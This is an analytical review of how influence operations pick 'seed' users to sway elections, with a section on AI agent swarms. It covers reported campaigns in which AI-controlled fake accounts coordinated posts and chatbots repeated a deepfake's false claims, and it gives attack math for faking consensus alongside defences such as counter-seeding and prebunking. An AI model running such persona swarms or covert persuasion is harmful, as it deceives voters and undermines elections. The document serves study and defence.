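In September 2024 the US Department of Justice charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that journalists identified as Tenet Media. The company hired right-wing American commentators, two of whom had more than a million YouTube subscribers each. According to the indictment, the commentators were told the money came from a wealthy European investor, who did not exist. Prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of any crime, and several of them called themselves victims.

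Tenet published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. The cost was about 60 cents per view, a high price for an audience that largely followed these commentators already. The prosecutors said the aim was to deepen divisions in the United States, which is closer to the discord that Tu and colleagues modelled than to winning votes for one candidate.

In August 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that Chorus, a programme for creators who support the US Democrats, was offering some of them up to $8,000 a month. The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which does not have to name its donors. The contracts Lorenz described restricted what creators could disclose about the arrangement and required them to get permission before using the programme's resources to support or oppose a candidate. Chorus's founders disputed her account and said that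 creators kept control of what they published. Lorenz's report documents hidden funding, but it does not show that anyone paid for particular messages about a candidate.

Governments also run such networks at home. In Uganda's 2021 election, the people running accounts linked to the government worked together while hiding their identities or their connections to each other, a practice known as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook suspended the accounts, and the authorities then blocked Facebook (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026).

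### Seeds that can be manufactured

Recruiting influencers is slow, and any of them may reveal the scheme. An attacker can instead use AI to create seed users. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once.

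Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message on a schedule. AI agents can hold a conversation, answer an objection and stay in a community for months before an election. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also expect these agents to map social networks and find receptive communities. They add that an agent need not be at the centre of a network, because political mobilisation often begins at its edges.

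An automated seed account fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model better than a human seed in one respect, because a program can keep promoting the same candidate indefinitely. However, Nasim and Fay's experiment showed that it may not do so reliably.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows a new account. A seed influences people only as far as they give weight to what it posts. Suppose a voter has stubbornness 0.5 and rates the target candidate at 0.4, as do all her contacts, and rates the only rival at 0.5. If manufactured accounts with an opinion of 1 take up a share a of her attention, her opinion of the target after one round is

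0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × [(1 − a) × 0.4 + a × 1] = 0.4 + 0.3a.

She prefers the target only if a is above one third. A single stranger will not get that much of her attention, but dozens of seemingly independent accounts together might. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues emphasise this danger. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to share it, and a swarm can fake that number. A swarm could therefore matter most where people need to hear something from several contacts before they act.

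### AI-run accounts in the elections of 2026

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write or translate posts.
2. People direct a set of invented personas.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
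4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

They expect mixed operations, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility and AI supplies volume, to come before fully autonomous ones.

A *New York Times* investigation published a few weeks earlier had found operations that may reach the third level. According to the reprint *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on such models had handled every stage of a campaign. The newspaper's sources also called the campaigns crude.

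One of these operations concerned an election. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran roughly 1,000 AI-controlled accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's 2026 election, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT*. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about a tenth worked, and the agents had commented on posts to boost engagement, with little success. He denied running an influence campaign and called the work defensive research. His remark is the only public indication of the accounts' effect, and he had an interest in playing it down. Posting on both sides would also make more sense as a test than as a way to help one candidate.

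*Deepfakes, Noise and Doubt*, by the research company Graphika, describes other campaigns that the company observed within six weeks in 2026, around elections in Bangladesh, Colombia and the Tibetan community. Their operators used AI to fabricate videos, write in local languages and coordinate posts by many fake accounts. Around Sweden's election that September, researchers found thousands of suspicious accounts following political figures, according to Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026). Fake followers don't persuade anyone directly, but they make a person look more influential, which would also mislead an attacker who chose seeds by counting followers.

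In the US midterms, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct, in an attempt at destructive control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. A chatbot that repeats such claims spreads them to people with no connection to the original accounts, which a model of links between users does not capture.

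None of these reports measures an effect on votes, and engagement figures from other AI-assisted operations are mostly low. In *Cheap Tricks*, Graphika concludes from such figures that these operations still reach few real users. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI reports little or no visible engagement with most posts from an operation that attacked the company. But these figures cover only detected operations, and those that escape notice may do better. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

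### Has anyone used the algorithms?

No public evidence shows that any operation in these cases chose its seeds using influence maximisation, opinion maximisation or a related algorithm. Where investigators have described how organisers found people or accounts to spread a message, the methods were simpler.

| Operation | Who carried the message | How the organisers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Georgescu livestreams (alleged) | TikTok influencers | Large reach among people interested in the election |
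| Tenet Media (alleged) | Political commentators | Large existing audiences |
| Chorus | Democratic-leaning creators | Enrolment in a programme |
| IntelEye | AI agents | Purchase of ready-made accounts |

The intelligence services also linked Romania's paid influencers to FameUp, an online marketplace for promotional work. An advertiser on such a marketplace publishes an offer and hires from those who accept it, so the influencers partly choose themselves. This selection is closer to random seeding than to the greedy algorithm. The result of Akbarpour and colleagues suggests that the attacker may lose little reach this way, provided the message spreads easily and a few more influencers are cheap to hire.

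Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which openly used a network map, is the documented election case closest to seed selection. It asked supporters to share their lists of Facebook friends, compared the lists with its voter data and suggested which friends each supporter should contact. Michael Scherer reported in *Time* that more than 600,000 supporters had reached over five million people in this way. This differs from seed selection because the campaign chose whom its volunteers should contact but did not select the volunteers themselves.

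The lack of evidence that anyone has used seed-selection algorithms is only weak support for the view that nobody has. Investigators usually see accounts, posts and payments, which seldom reveal how an operation chose its seed users. An influencer selected by an algorithm may look just like one an agency picked for her popularity. A leaked plan or the software itself would be much better evidence. Schroeder and colleagues discuss network mapping, but they describe what agents could do and report no case in which an operation selected seeds this way.

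## When seeding counts as misuse, and whether to publish the methods

Barack Obama's volunteers in 2012 and the commentators at Tenet Media both carried political messages to people who trusted them. The same mathematics of seeding applies to both campaigns, though few people would judge them alike. Health workers in Honduras also used seeds to teach families about infant care. Wang and colleagues list public health, elections and marketing as uses for one algorithm, and note that lowering opinion is equivalent to raising it. A program that finds the best people to recommend a vaccine could therefore also be used to discredit it.

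If some seeding is wrong, it must be because of something the models leave out. That could be hidden payment, false content, fake identities, foreign or illegal money, the use of personal data, or the choice of people for their leverage over others. We can test these by starting with an innocent case and changing one feature at a time. Suppose Maya, a nurse, tells her friends online that candidate C voted to keep the local hospital open. She is an unpaid volunteer, uses her own name, and is telling the truth.

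### Secret payment

Suppose C's campaign secretly pays Maya to post the same sentence. Her friends learn the same fact, so the wrong cannot be that they were misled about the hospital. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the wrong lies in the concealment. They define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, including influence that breaks assumptions people can normally rely on. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, with arguments or incentives. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, but the person knows this is happening.

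One of their examples resembles Maya's case. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If alcohol companies had bribed the officials, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the warning would still be true, but the public would rightly feel manipulated. Maya's friends likewise assume that she speaks for herself.

The earlier example of manufactured accounts illustrates how this assumption helps the campaign. The voter in that example switched to the target candidate only if the accounts took up more than a third of her attention. Suppose Maya's friend Ben is in that voter's position. If he gives Maya half his attention, C gains his vote. If he learned of the payment and cut her share to a tenth, he would stay with the rival. The tenth is an invented figure, but any campaign that insists on secrecy presumably expects disclosure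 to reduce its seed users' influence.

Paying someone to post is not wrong in itself, because an openly paid post doesn't mislead readers about where the message came from. An unpaid volunteer who presents the campaign's script as her own spontaneous thought does mislead her friends about this, though it probably harms them less than hidden payment would.

### False claims and invented people

Suppose instead that Maya, unpaid again, writes that C saved the hospital when she knows that C voted to close it. She is deceiving her friends, and Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation. If she believes the claim because the campaign told her it was true, the campaign is the manipulator, since Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional. A seed can therefore be deceived by the scheme that uses them, as Tenet's commentators were if the indictment is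 right about what they knew.

Fake identities can mislead people even when every statement about a candidate is true. Suppose that, instead of twenty real nurses each posting a true statement about a hospital, one organiser posts it from the accounts of twenty invented nurses. Readers will be wrong about how many people hold the view and whether they reached it independently. Susser and colleagues give a related example of manipulation with true information, in which someone points out what a person's friends believe, hoping the person will follow them.

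Using one pseudonym is different from posing as many people. A hospital employee who fears dismissal and posts from a single unnamed account hides her name, but her readers can see that they don't know her identity.

### Foreign money and personal data

Suppose Maya's post carries an honest label naming who paid for it, either a local donor or a foreign company that may not legally spend money on the election. Ben can take the label into account either way, so nobody manipulates him. But the company wrongs the electorate as a whole by breaking a rule meant to keep the contest fair and under citizens' control. A local donor who exceeds a spending limit does something similar. Disclosure removes the objection to Maya's payment in the earlier case, but here it only makes the breach easier to spot.

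Personal data raise two problems. The first is how a campaign gets the data. It could ask Maya which of her friends would want to know about the hospital, or it could buy records that show which of them are ill. Buying the records invades the friends' privacy even if the campaign never sends them anything. The second problem is how the campaign uses what it knows. Susser and colleagues think targeting makes hidden influence worse, because someone who knows a person's weaknesses can exploit them.

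This is hard to apply to a friend with a chronic illness, who has unusually good reason to care how C voted but is also unusually easy to frighten. The same record identifies her on both counts, so the objection has to depend on the message. Telling her how C voted gives her a reason, but playing on her fear of dying without care exploits a weakness, and does so more effectively if she doesn't know why she received the message.

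### Choosing people for their leverage

All the algorithms covered so far choose people for their effect on others. Suppose two campaigns openly ask Maya to post the true sentence. One asks her because she works at the hospital and can answer questions about it, and the other asks because a program ranked her highly for her connections. Her friends see the same words and the same label in both cases. Susser and colleagues' account gives little reason to object, since most people know that campaigns seek out well-connected people.

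Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. His counterexamples include a father who openly makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip, and an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will miss a promotion. Susser and colleagues consider such cases and argue that people who know what someone is doing to them still make their own decision, perhaps for a bad reason, unless the pressure is strong enough to be coercion.

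Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. The victim then seems partly responsible for preventing it, and governments may prefer teaching voters to spot tricks over restraining the people who use them. This objection is much weaker against *Online Manipulation*, where Susser and colleagues propose judging practices by whether the influencer tried to hide them, even if the attempt failed.

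In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they use a method to make another person do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons there may be to do so. Seed selection fits this definition closely, because an algorithm that maximises votes doesn't take reasons into account. It gives Maya the same score whether she explains C's record or just writes "Vote C". A campaign that doesn't care which she does is careless in Klenk's sense, even if everything it does is public.

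But a campaign can first choose a message that gives voters a reason to support C, and then use the algorithm to decide who should spread it. So choosing people for their leverage doesn't by itself make a campaign manipulative, even by Klenk's test. He also says that manipulation is often permissible, for instance when parents steer young children, so his test can identify manipulation without settling whether it is wrong. The test would also be hard to enforce, because carelessness is a state of mind. Concealment seems a better criterion for separating campaigning from misuse, partly because secret payments leave records.

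### Friends and advertisements

A defender of seeding can reply that a message from a friend respects voters at least as much as an advertisement does. Ben can question Maya, and she has to face him later if she misleads him. A thirty-second advertisement offers him neither safeguard. Relying on a friend who has followed the race closely is also a sensible way to decide. Susser and colleagues accept that other people always influence our choices, and that autonomy does not require us to be free of influence.

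This is a good defence of open seeding but not of secret seeding, because viewers of an advertisement know what it is and can discount it. Susser and colleagues criticise "native advertising", which looks like news or an ordinary post, for hiding that it is advertising, and a secretly paid friend does the same in a more personal way. They also argue that political choices need stronger protection than purchases, so a practice tolerated in marketing is not automatically acceptable in an election.

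Disclosure labels tend to get lost as recommendations pass through a network. Suppose Maya discloses her payment, Ben finds her convincing anyway, and he recommends C to Cara without mentioning the money. Cara assumes that Ben speaks for himself, and she is right, because he made up his mind knowing who had paid Maya. If Maya had hidden the payment, Ben would be passing on a judgement he might not have formed had he known about it, and Cara could not find this out even by asking him. Disclosure by the seeds therefore protects people further along the chain, even if they never see the label.

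Another objection is that hidden seeding may do voters little harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues against Susser and colleagues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. Field experiments on campaign contact give the objection some support, since they often found no effect on votes. In reply to a similar objection, Susser and colleagues say that manipulation interferes with how people decide, whatever they end up choosing. On their view, Maya's secret payment wrongs even a friend who would have voted for C anyway. Critics can object to a campaign's secrecy without evidence about votes, though they still need that evidence to judge how much the campaign damaged the election.

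The same standard applies to good causes. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim, but insist that the harm it does still has to be weighed against the benefit. A vaccination drive that secretly paid its seed users would need such a justification, and would seldom have one, since health workers can usually recruit people openly.

### How researchers describe their own attacks

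Researchers who publish very similar algorithms describe them in very different ways.

| Paper | Purpose or setting | Who chooses the seeds or stooges |
|---|---|---|
| Wilder and Vorobeychik | A threat to election integrity | A malicious outsider |
| Ristache and colleagues | Protecting elections from improper influence | Someone who wants party Y to win |
| Corò and colleagues | Social influence in political campaigns | An attacker with a budget |
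| Saha and colleagues | Improving a candidate's odds of winning | A "target campaigner" |
| Wang and colleagues | "Public opinion governance" | Unspecified |

Wilder and Vorobeychik use transparency to distinguish legitimate influence from misuse, much as Susser and colleagues do. They consider political advertising and news legitimate, and often essential to democracy, when sufficiently transparent, but they worry about social media, where it is harder to see who is behind a message. Corò and colleagues discuss both ordinary campaigning and an attacker who may spread fake news, but do not say what separates them.

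Saha and colleagues suggest applying their method to presidential elections, votes in parliament and referendums such as the one on Scottish independence. They present the simulated reversal of the ACM election as evidence that the method is useful, whereas Wilder and Vorobeychik would probably have presented it as a warning.

An algorithm developed to help protect elections can also be used to sway them. The algorithms in *Countering Election Sway*, by Ristache and colleagues, choose stooges who would sway an election. The researchers argue that identifying these pivotal people is vital for understanding how to protect a network. That is plausible, but identifying them does not itself protect the network. None of the five papers lists a defence among its main contributions.

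Wang and colleagues include no ethics statement and test no defence. In their limitations section, they discuss slow running times when stubbornness is low and ties between equally influential people, but do not mention misuse.

Some conferences ask whether a paper discusses possible harm to society. The checklist in *Towards Effective Planning Strategies for Dynamic Opinion Networks* (2024) includes this question, with disinformation and fake profiles as examples. The answer given is yes, with a reference to the paper's conclusion. Under the guidelines, a paper that improves a generic tool, such as a method for training neural networks faster, does not need a warning, but one with a direct path to a harmful application does. An algorithm that maximises one candidate's votes surely has such a path, though a general method for estimating average opinions probably does not.

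### Should the methods be public?

Wilder and Vorobeychik's results are a good argument for publication. Corò and colleagues still mention computational difficulty as a possible barrier to manipulation, and an election authority that relied on it could learn of its mistake from the published experiments. Secrecy would also have kept little from attackers. The greedy algorithm has been public for decades, and Wilder and Vorobeychik point out that existing influence maximisation techniques would let their attacks run on much larger networks.

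Faster algorithms are harder to justify on these grounds. Wang and colleagues made an exact calculation practical on networks of tens of millions of people and published every step. Attackers can use the method immediately, but it helps defenders only if some countermeasure needs the same calculation. Published attacks also help people develop new ones. Biondi and colleagues adapted the methods of Ristache and colleagues less than two years after those methods were published.

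Defenders could run the same algorithms and monitor the people the algorithms select, but this would probably miss many attacks. The best seeds change with the time horizon, and an attacker who recruits a few more people at random may do almost as well with people the defenders aren't monitoring.

Attackers mostly lack accurate knowledge of voters' opinions, seeds who will cooperate, and messages that persuade, and these papers provide none of them. No known operation has used the algorithms, which makes publishing them less dangerous but also less useful to defenders. Theorems and tests on small public networks therefore seem safe to publish. The case for withholding is stronger for ready-to-run code that comes with estimates of real people's political opinions, because attackers mostly lack such estimates.

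Researchers who publish an attack could also help defenders more with little extra work, because they already have the network, the opinion model and the attacker's seeds. They could give a defender the same number of seeds, run the simulation again and report how many votes the attacker still wins.

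## Defences that protect or counter-influence voters

Wilder and Vorobeychik's 2017 model had an attacker but no defender. Their 2018 paper, *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation*, added a defender, such as a social media platform or a news organisation, that can label a false story or answer it with accurate information. The paper also replaced the links between voters with advertising channels. The attacker places the story on these channels, each of which reaches certain voters directly, and the model leaves out any later sharing between voters.

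### Choosing which channels to protect

Two candidates stand, A and B, and the attacker wants A to win. The attacker picks a fixed number of channels to use, and the defender picks a fixed number to protect. An attacked channel u persuades each supporter v of B whom it reaches with probability p_uv. Protecting a channel makes each voter it reaches immune with probability q_uv. The expected number of voters who switch to A is

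sum over B's supporters v of [product over protected channels u of (1 − q_uv)] × [1 − product over attacked channels u of (1 − p_uv)].

The bracket with q is the chance that the voter has not become immune, and the bracket with p is the chance that at least one attacked channel persuades them. The attacker wants to maximise the total and the defender wants to minimise it, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

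A predictable defender does badly in this game. Suppose one channel reaches 300 of B's supporters and another reaches 100 different ones. Each side chooses one channel, the attacker to use and the defender to protect. An attack persuades a fifth of the supporters it reaches, which is 60 or 20 voters, but persuades nobody if the channel is protected. If the defender always protects the larger channel, the attacker uses the smaller one and wins 20 votes. If the defender instead protects the larger channel 75% of the time, at random, the attacker wins 15 votes on average with either channel. When the attacker also randomises, using the smaller channel 75% of the time, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a *Nash equilibrium*. The defender could publish its probabilities in advance, as long as the draw stays secret.

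With 100 channels, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to protect 20 of them, so a computer cannot compare them all. If each voter has only one channel, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each channel, and the computer can play the game against itself. In each round, each side scores the channels by how well they would have done against the opponent's earlier choices, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the channels with the highest results. After the last round, the defender picks a round at random and protects the channels it chose in that round. With enough rounds, this strategy comes as close to the equilibrium as the defender likes.

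If voters have several channels, finding the best defence is NP-hard, and so is approximating it beyond a certain accuracy. Wilder and Vorobeychik's algorithm adjusts the attacker's probabilities step by step and chooses the defender's response greedily at each step. It guarantees that at most about twice as many voters switch as under the best defence, but only if the defender can protect more channels than the best defence does. For 500 voters and an allowed error of one vote, the defender needs at least six times as many channels. The usual guarantee for greedy algorithms, that they prevent at least 63% as many switches as the best defence, doesn't limit the ratio between the numbers of voters who still switch. If the best defence prevents all of 100 switches and a greedy one prevents 63, then 37 voters switch instead of none, which is more than any multiple of the best result.

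The defender also has to know whom voters support, since only B's supporters can switch. Wilder and Vorobeychik study three kinds of uncertainty:

- Both sides know only each voter's probability of supporting B. The algorithm uses these probabilities in place of the actual preferences.
- The attacker knows the actual preferences and the defender knows only how likely each pattern of preferences is. The algorithm draws many possible electorates and trains a separate attacker for each.
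- The defender's estimate may be wrong for a certain number of voters, in the worst possible way. The algorithm treats each such voter as an extra channel that always persuades and that nobody can protect.

The guarantees stay the same in all three cases. In the experiments, the first two kinds of uncertainty barely changed the number of switchers, but the defender lost votes in proportion to the number of errors of the third kind.

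These experiments used a Yahoo record of advertisers' bids on phrases, treating 100 phrases as channels and 500 advertisers' accounts as voters. Preferences were random, and all the probabilities were random values between 0 and 0.2. Without any extra channels, the defence was within 6% of the best possible on average. But even a large defence budget could not stop the attack, partly because protecting a channel made only a tenth of its voters immune on average. A moderate budget achieved most of the possible reduction against an attacker who used many channels. Even a large budget achieved little against an attacker who used only a few, because the two sides seldom chose the same channels, which is discouraging for anyone defending against a few well-chosen seeds. The attacker may have gained so little from knowing voters' preferences because they were random, so no channel had an unusual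 concentration of B's supporters.

With three or more candidates, the defender would need a different objective. A defender who counts all vote switches equally may protect the wrong channels, because a vote the target takes from the strongest rival can change the margin more than one taken from a minor candidate.

### Sending a correction after a false story

When people do pass the story on, a defender can send a correction after it. In *counter-seeding*, also called *influence blocking*, the defender chooses k people to start the correction so that it reaches as many others as possible before the story does. Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011), in *Limiting the spread of misinformation in social networks*, model both messages as cascades. People believe whichever message reaches them first and never change their minds, and the correction wins ties. The defender detects the story r rounds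 after it starts. If everyone passes the correction on, it saves a person exactly when

r + (number of links from the nearest correction seed) ≤ (number of links from the story's source).

The distance from the source counts only links along which the story actually travels.

Suppose candidate C leads A by 15 votes when Ana, the attacker's seed, starts a false story about C. Ana tells Ben, Ben tells Cara in the next round, and Cara tells her ten friends in the round after that. The friends have no other links. Ben, Cara and the friends all support C, but will vote for A if they believe the story. The defender can choose one seed.

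| Detected after | Best correction seed | People saved | C's final lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Ben | 12 | 15 |
| 2 rounds | Cara | 11 | 13 |
| 3 rounds | Any of the friends | 1 | −7 |
| 4 rounds | Nobody | 0 | −9 |

A defender who waits for a third round loses ten people and the election. By then Cara believes the story and is telling her friends, so a correction can save only the friend who receives it directly. *Reverse Prevention Sampling for Misinformation Mitigation in Social Networks* (2018) notes that some researchers let the false story win ties. Under that rule, the defender would have to act one round earlier to get each of these results.

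Choosing the best correction seeds is NP-hard. The greedy algorithm saves at least 63% as many people as the best choice if everyone passes the correction on, or if any link that carries one message would also carry the other. Budak and colleagues show that diminishing returns can fail when people are more willing to repeat the story than the correction. Suppose Fay hears the story from both Dev and Eli, neither of whom would pass on a correction. Saving Dev alone doesn't protect Fay, because Eli still tells her. Saving Eli as well does protect her, so the second seed adds more than the first.

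In simulations on Facebook networks, the delay before a correction started mattered far more than the algorithm used to choose its seeds. On a network of 12,814 users in Santa Barbara, a correction from a single seed protected 90–95% of the people whom the false story would otherwise have reached, assuming that everyone passed the correction on and that it started a fifth of the way through the story's spread. When both messages spread equally well, ten seeds protected 72% on average. Corrections quickly became less effective with longer delays, and every method did badly when the correction started 70% of the way through. Corrections also did worse when the story started with a well-connected person.

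An election adds a deadline, because a story does no harm if it reaches people after they have voted. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts only the people the story reaches in time. It proves that the greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee whichever message wins ties, and gives a method up to a thousand times faster. But in its model the defender knows all the attacker's seeds and starts at the same moment, so there is no delay in detection. The deadline also restricts an attacker who releases the story late to leave no time for a correction. If the vote in the example takes place after two rounds, the story doesn't reach Cara's friends before the vote, and the attacker loses most of its reach.

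A late correction has a better chance of working if people keep adjusting their opinions. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the equilibrium does not depend on when a counter-seed starts, so a delay matters only if the vote comes before opinions have settled. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025) uses a related model, in which a defender replies to the attacker's messages. Real corrections may be less effective, however. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that false claims continue to affect people's reasoning after a correction, and that corrections mostly reach people who already had doubts.

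### Warning people in advance

Furutani and colleagues study *prebunking*, which warns people about false claims or common tricks before they encounter them. In their model, someone who receives a false story believes and shares it with probability q, and otherwise recognises it as false and shares a correction. Prebunking multiplies q by 1 − ε, where ε is the strength of the warning. If q is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, the chance of believing the story falls to 0.4. When the warning works, the person who has just received the story shares a correction, so the defender does not have to detect the story first.

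Finding the best people to warn is NP-hard, but the greedy algorithm again guarantees about 63% of the largest possible spread of corrections. Furutani and colleagues tested a faster method on two networks of Twitter users who had shared news, one with about 31,000 users and 33,000 links and the other with about 76,000 users and 85,000 links. They warned up to 200 users in each. Warning random people had almost no effect. Warning the most gullible did not help much either, presumably because many of them would never have received the story. The best targets were likely both to receive the story and to believe it. With so few warnings to give, a defender apparently cannot replace well-chosen targets with a few more random ones, as an attacker often can with seeds.

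To find these targets, the defender needs an estimate of each person's gullibility. Furutani and colleagues based theirs on how much false news each user had shared, although most users had shared only one item of any kind. Adding errors to the estimates weakened the defence. The defence worked almost equally well when the defender knew only the average strength of a warning instead of its effect on each person. Timing is harder to get right, because prebunking works best just before people see the false claim, and its effect can wear off. In the model, anyone who hears the correction first believes it, which is doubtful when the story is about a politician they dislike.

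### Protecting private opinions

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, apply the idea of protection to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Everyone starts with a private opinion of 0, and the attacker moves each person i's to s_i in order to create disagreement between people who are linked. The defender makes some people harder to move, for instance by teaching them to recognise fake accounts. This sets a price w_i for each person, and the attacker can afford any changes that satisfy

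sum over all people i of w_i s_i² ≤ R²,

where R² is the attacker's budget. The defender's resources are also limited, for example by a rule that the prices must average 1.

Suppose Ben is linked to Ana and Cara, who are not linked to each other. All links have strength 1, everyone gives their private opinion a weight of 1, and the attacker's budget is 1. If all three prices are 1, the attacker's best plan is to raise Ana's private opinion by 0.71 and lower Cara's by the same amount. After everyone has averaged, Ana expresses an opinion of 0.35, Cara expresses −0.35 and Ben stays at 0, so disagreement is 2 × 0.35², or about 0.25. The best protection raises the prices for Ana and Cara to 1.125 and lowers Ben's to 0.75, even though he has the most links. With these prices, the attacker can cause disagreement of at most 0.22.

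Gaitonde and colleagues show that a defender who knows the network can efficiently find the best way to divide protection among voters. They use convex optimisation, in which any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Few problems in this field can be solved exactly, and this result assumes that the attacker wants discord and that everyone agrees at the start.

If the attacker instead wants to move everyone's opinions as far as possible from 0, the shape of the network makes no difference. With equal prices, the best attack shifts every private opinion by the same amount. Unequal prices cannot help the defender here, because shifting everyone by c costs c² times the sum of the prices, however the defender divides that sum. Under plurality, voters close to switching need the most protection, and the convex method does not apply because the number of votes jumps when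 a voter changes sides.

A defender who cares about votes could run an attack algorithm and protect the people it selects. Ristache and colleagues say their methods for choosing stooges are useful for this kind of defence. But the attacker can respond by choosing other people. In the four-voter example by Saha and colleagues, seeding voter 3 wins A all four votes. If the defender prevents voter 3 from being recruited, the attacker can seed voter 4, and A still wins by three votes to one. Protecting both voters leaves A with a tie, unless the attacker can seed voters 1 and 2 together. The defender therefore has to choose the protection that leaves the attacker's best remaining plan as weak as possible, as in the game over channels.

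### Manipulators among language-model agents

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, June 2026) tests several defences on agents run by language models, mainly GPT-4.1-mini. Each agent has an opinion from −1 to 1 on a topic such as remote working. At each step, one agent writes a post, and its followers read it and report their new opinions. Some agents post more often than others.

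The attacker turns two, four or six agents into manipulators, who start at whichever extreme they already lean towards and post more than before. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them: at random, by number of followers, by how often an agent lies on the shortest path between others, and by community. The community method gives each community a score of

(1 − |average opinion|) × (number of members).

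A community of 100 members with an average opinion of 0.2 scores 80, so it ranks above one of 150 with an average of 0.6, which scores 60. The method alternates between communities that lean one way and communities that lean the other, and picks well-connected members who share their community's leaning.

This method increased polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, more than the other three did. Adding manipulators made polarisation rise faster and further. As in the opinion models, manipulators who never changed their opinions had a much larger effect than those who still listened to others, and the influence of the second group often faded. But the manipulators mostly pushed agents further in the direction they already leaned. An agent who moves from 0.3 to 0.9 adds to polarisation without changing sides, so the experiment does not show that six manipulators could swing a vote.

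Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. One uses chosen agents as moderators, who are either always neutral or always take the opposite side to most of their neighbours. The other changes the platform for everyone, by

- adding neutral posts to people's feeds,
- showing random earlier posts,
- adding links between strangers,
- hiding half the posts by agents with strong opinions, or
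- making all agents more active.

Neutral and contrarian moderators both reduced the manipulators' effect, but polarisation generally stayed higher than it was without an attack. Contrarian moderators usually worked better than neutral ones in highly polarised networks. With no manipulators present, however, they could increase polarisation by exposing moderate agents to extreme views.

Making everyone more active was notably effective because it reduced the manipulators' share of posts. Suppose six manipulators have an activity of 1 and 94 other agents have an activity of 0.1. The manipulators then write 6 / (6 + 9.4), or 39%, of the posts. If everyone else's activity rises to 0.5, their share falls to 11%. A real platform could not easily get ordinary users to post five times as often, and an attacker with automated accounts could add more.

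An earlier simulation, described in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024), did include an election. Language-model agents used a social network before choosing between two candidates for mayor. One malicious agent among 20 seemed to wipe out the leading candidate's advantage within two and a half simulated hours, but one among 100 had little effect. The leader's advantage also disappeared, more slowly, in the run without a malicious agent, so this small experiment is weak evidence that manipulation changed the outcome. It does suggest that an attacker needs more manipulators in a larger electorate.

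### Does the defender need the attacker's powers?

Many of these defences require the defender to do what an attacker does. Counter-seeding recruits people for their influence on others. Prebunking uses a list of people likely to see and believe a false story, which an attacker would like to steal. Wilder and Vorobeychik advise defenders to gather information about voters' preferences. A government that builds these tools to protect an election could use them to help itself win the next election.

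Wilder and Vorobeychik's defender uses all its resources to protect B's supporters, because its payoff counts only voters who might switch from B to A. They nevertheless describe it as neutral, because it tries to limit malicious influence and does not care who wins. Protecting only B's supporters is reasonable if a known attacker is lying to help A. But if both sides spread false stories, or if the defender is wrong about who is behind one, the same algorithm gives B an unfair advantage. With several candidates, merely choosing which stories to correct can favour one of them.

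Another reply is that some defences interfere less than others. Furutani and colleagues say that blocking accounts raises concerns about censorship and free expression, and they consider corrections a more moderate method. They argue that prebunking is more ethically acceptable because people can still share what they like. This argument is most convincing when the warning teaches people to recognise a general trick, such as impersonation, without mentioning any candidate. The objection to scoring each person's gullibility still applies, although a defender could avoid the scores by warning everyone, which would take more resources.

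Disclosing who is behind a message addresses more of the objection. If a correction names the election authority as its source, voters can judge the authority's motives and candidates can complain. A secretly recruited counter-seed hides the sender just as a secretly paid influencer does, even if everything the counter-seed posts is true. The contrarian moderators are also hard to defend on grounds of openness, because they argue for whatever view is locally unpopular, whether or not they believe it.

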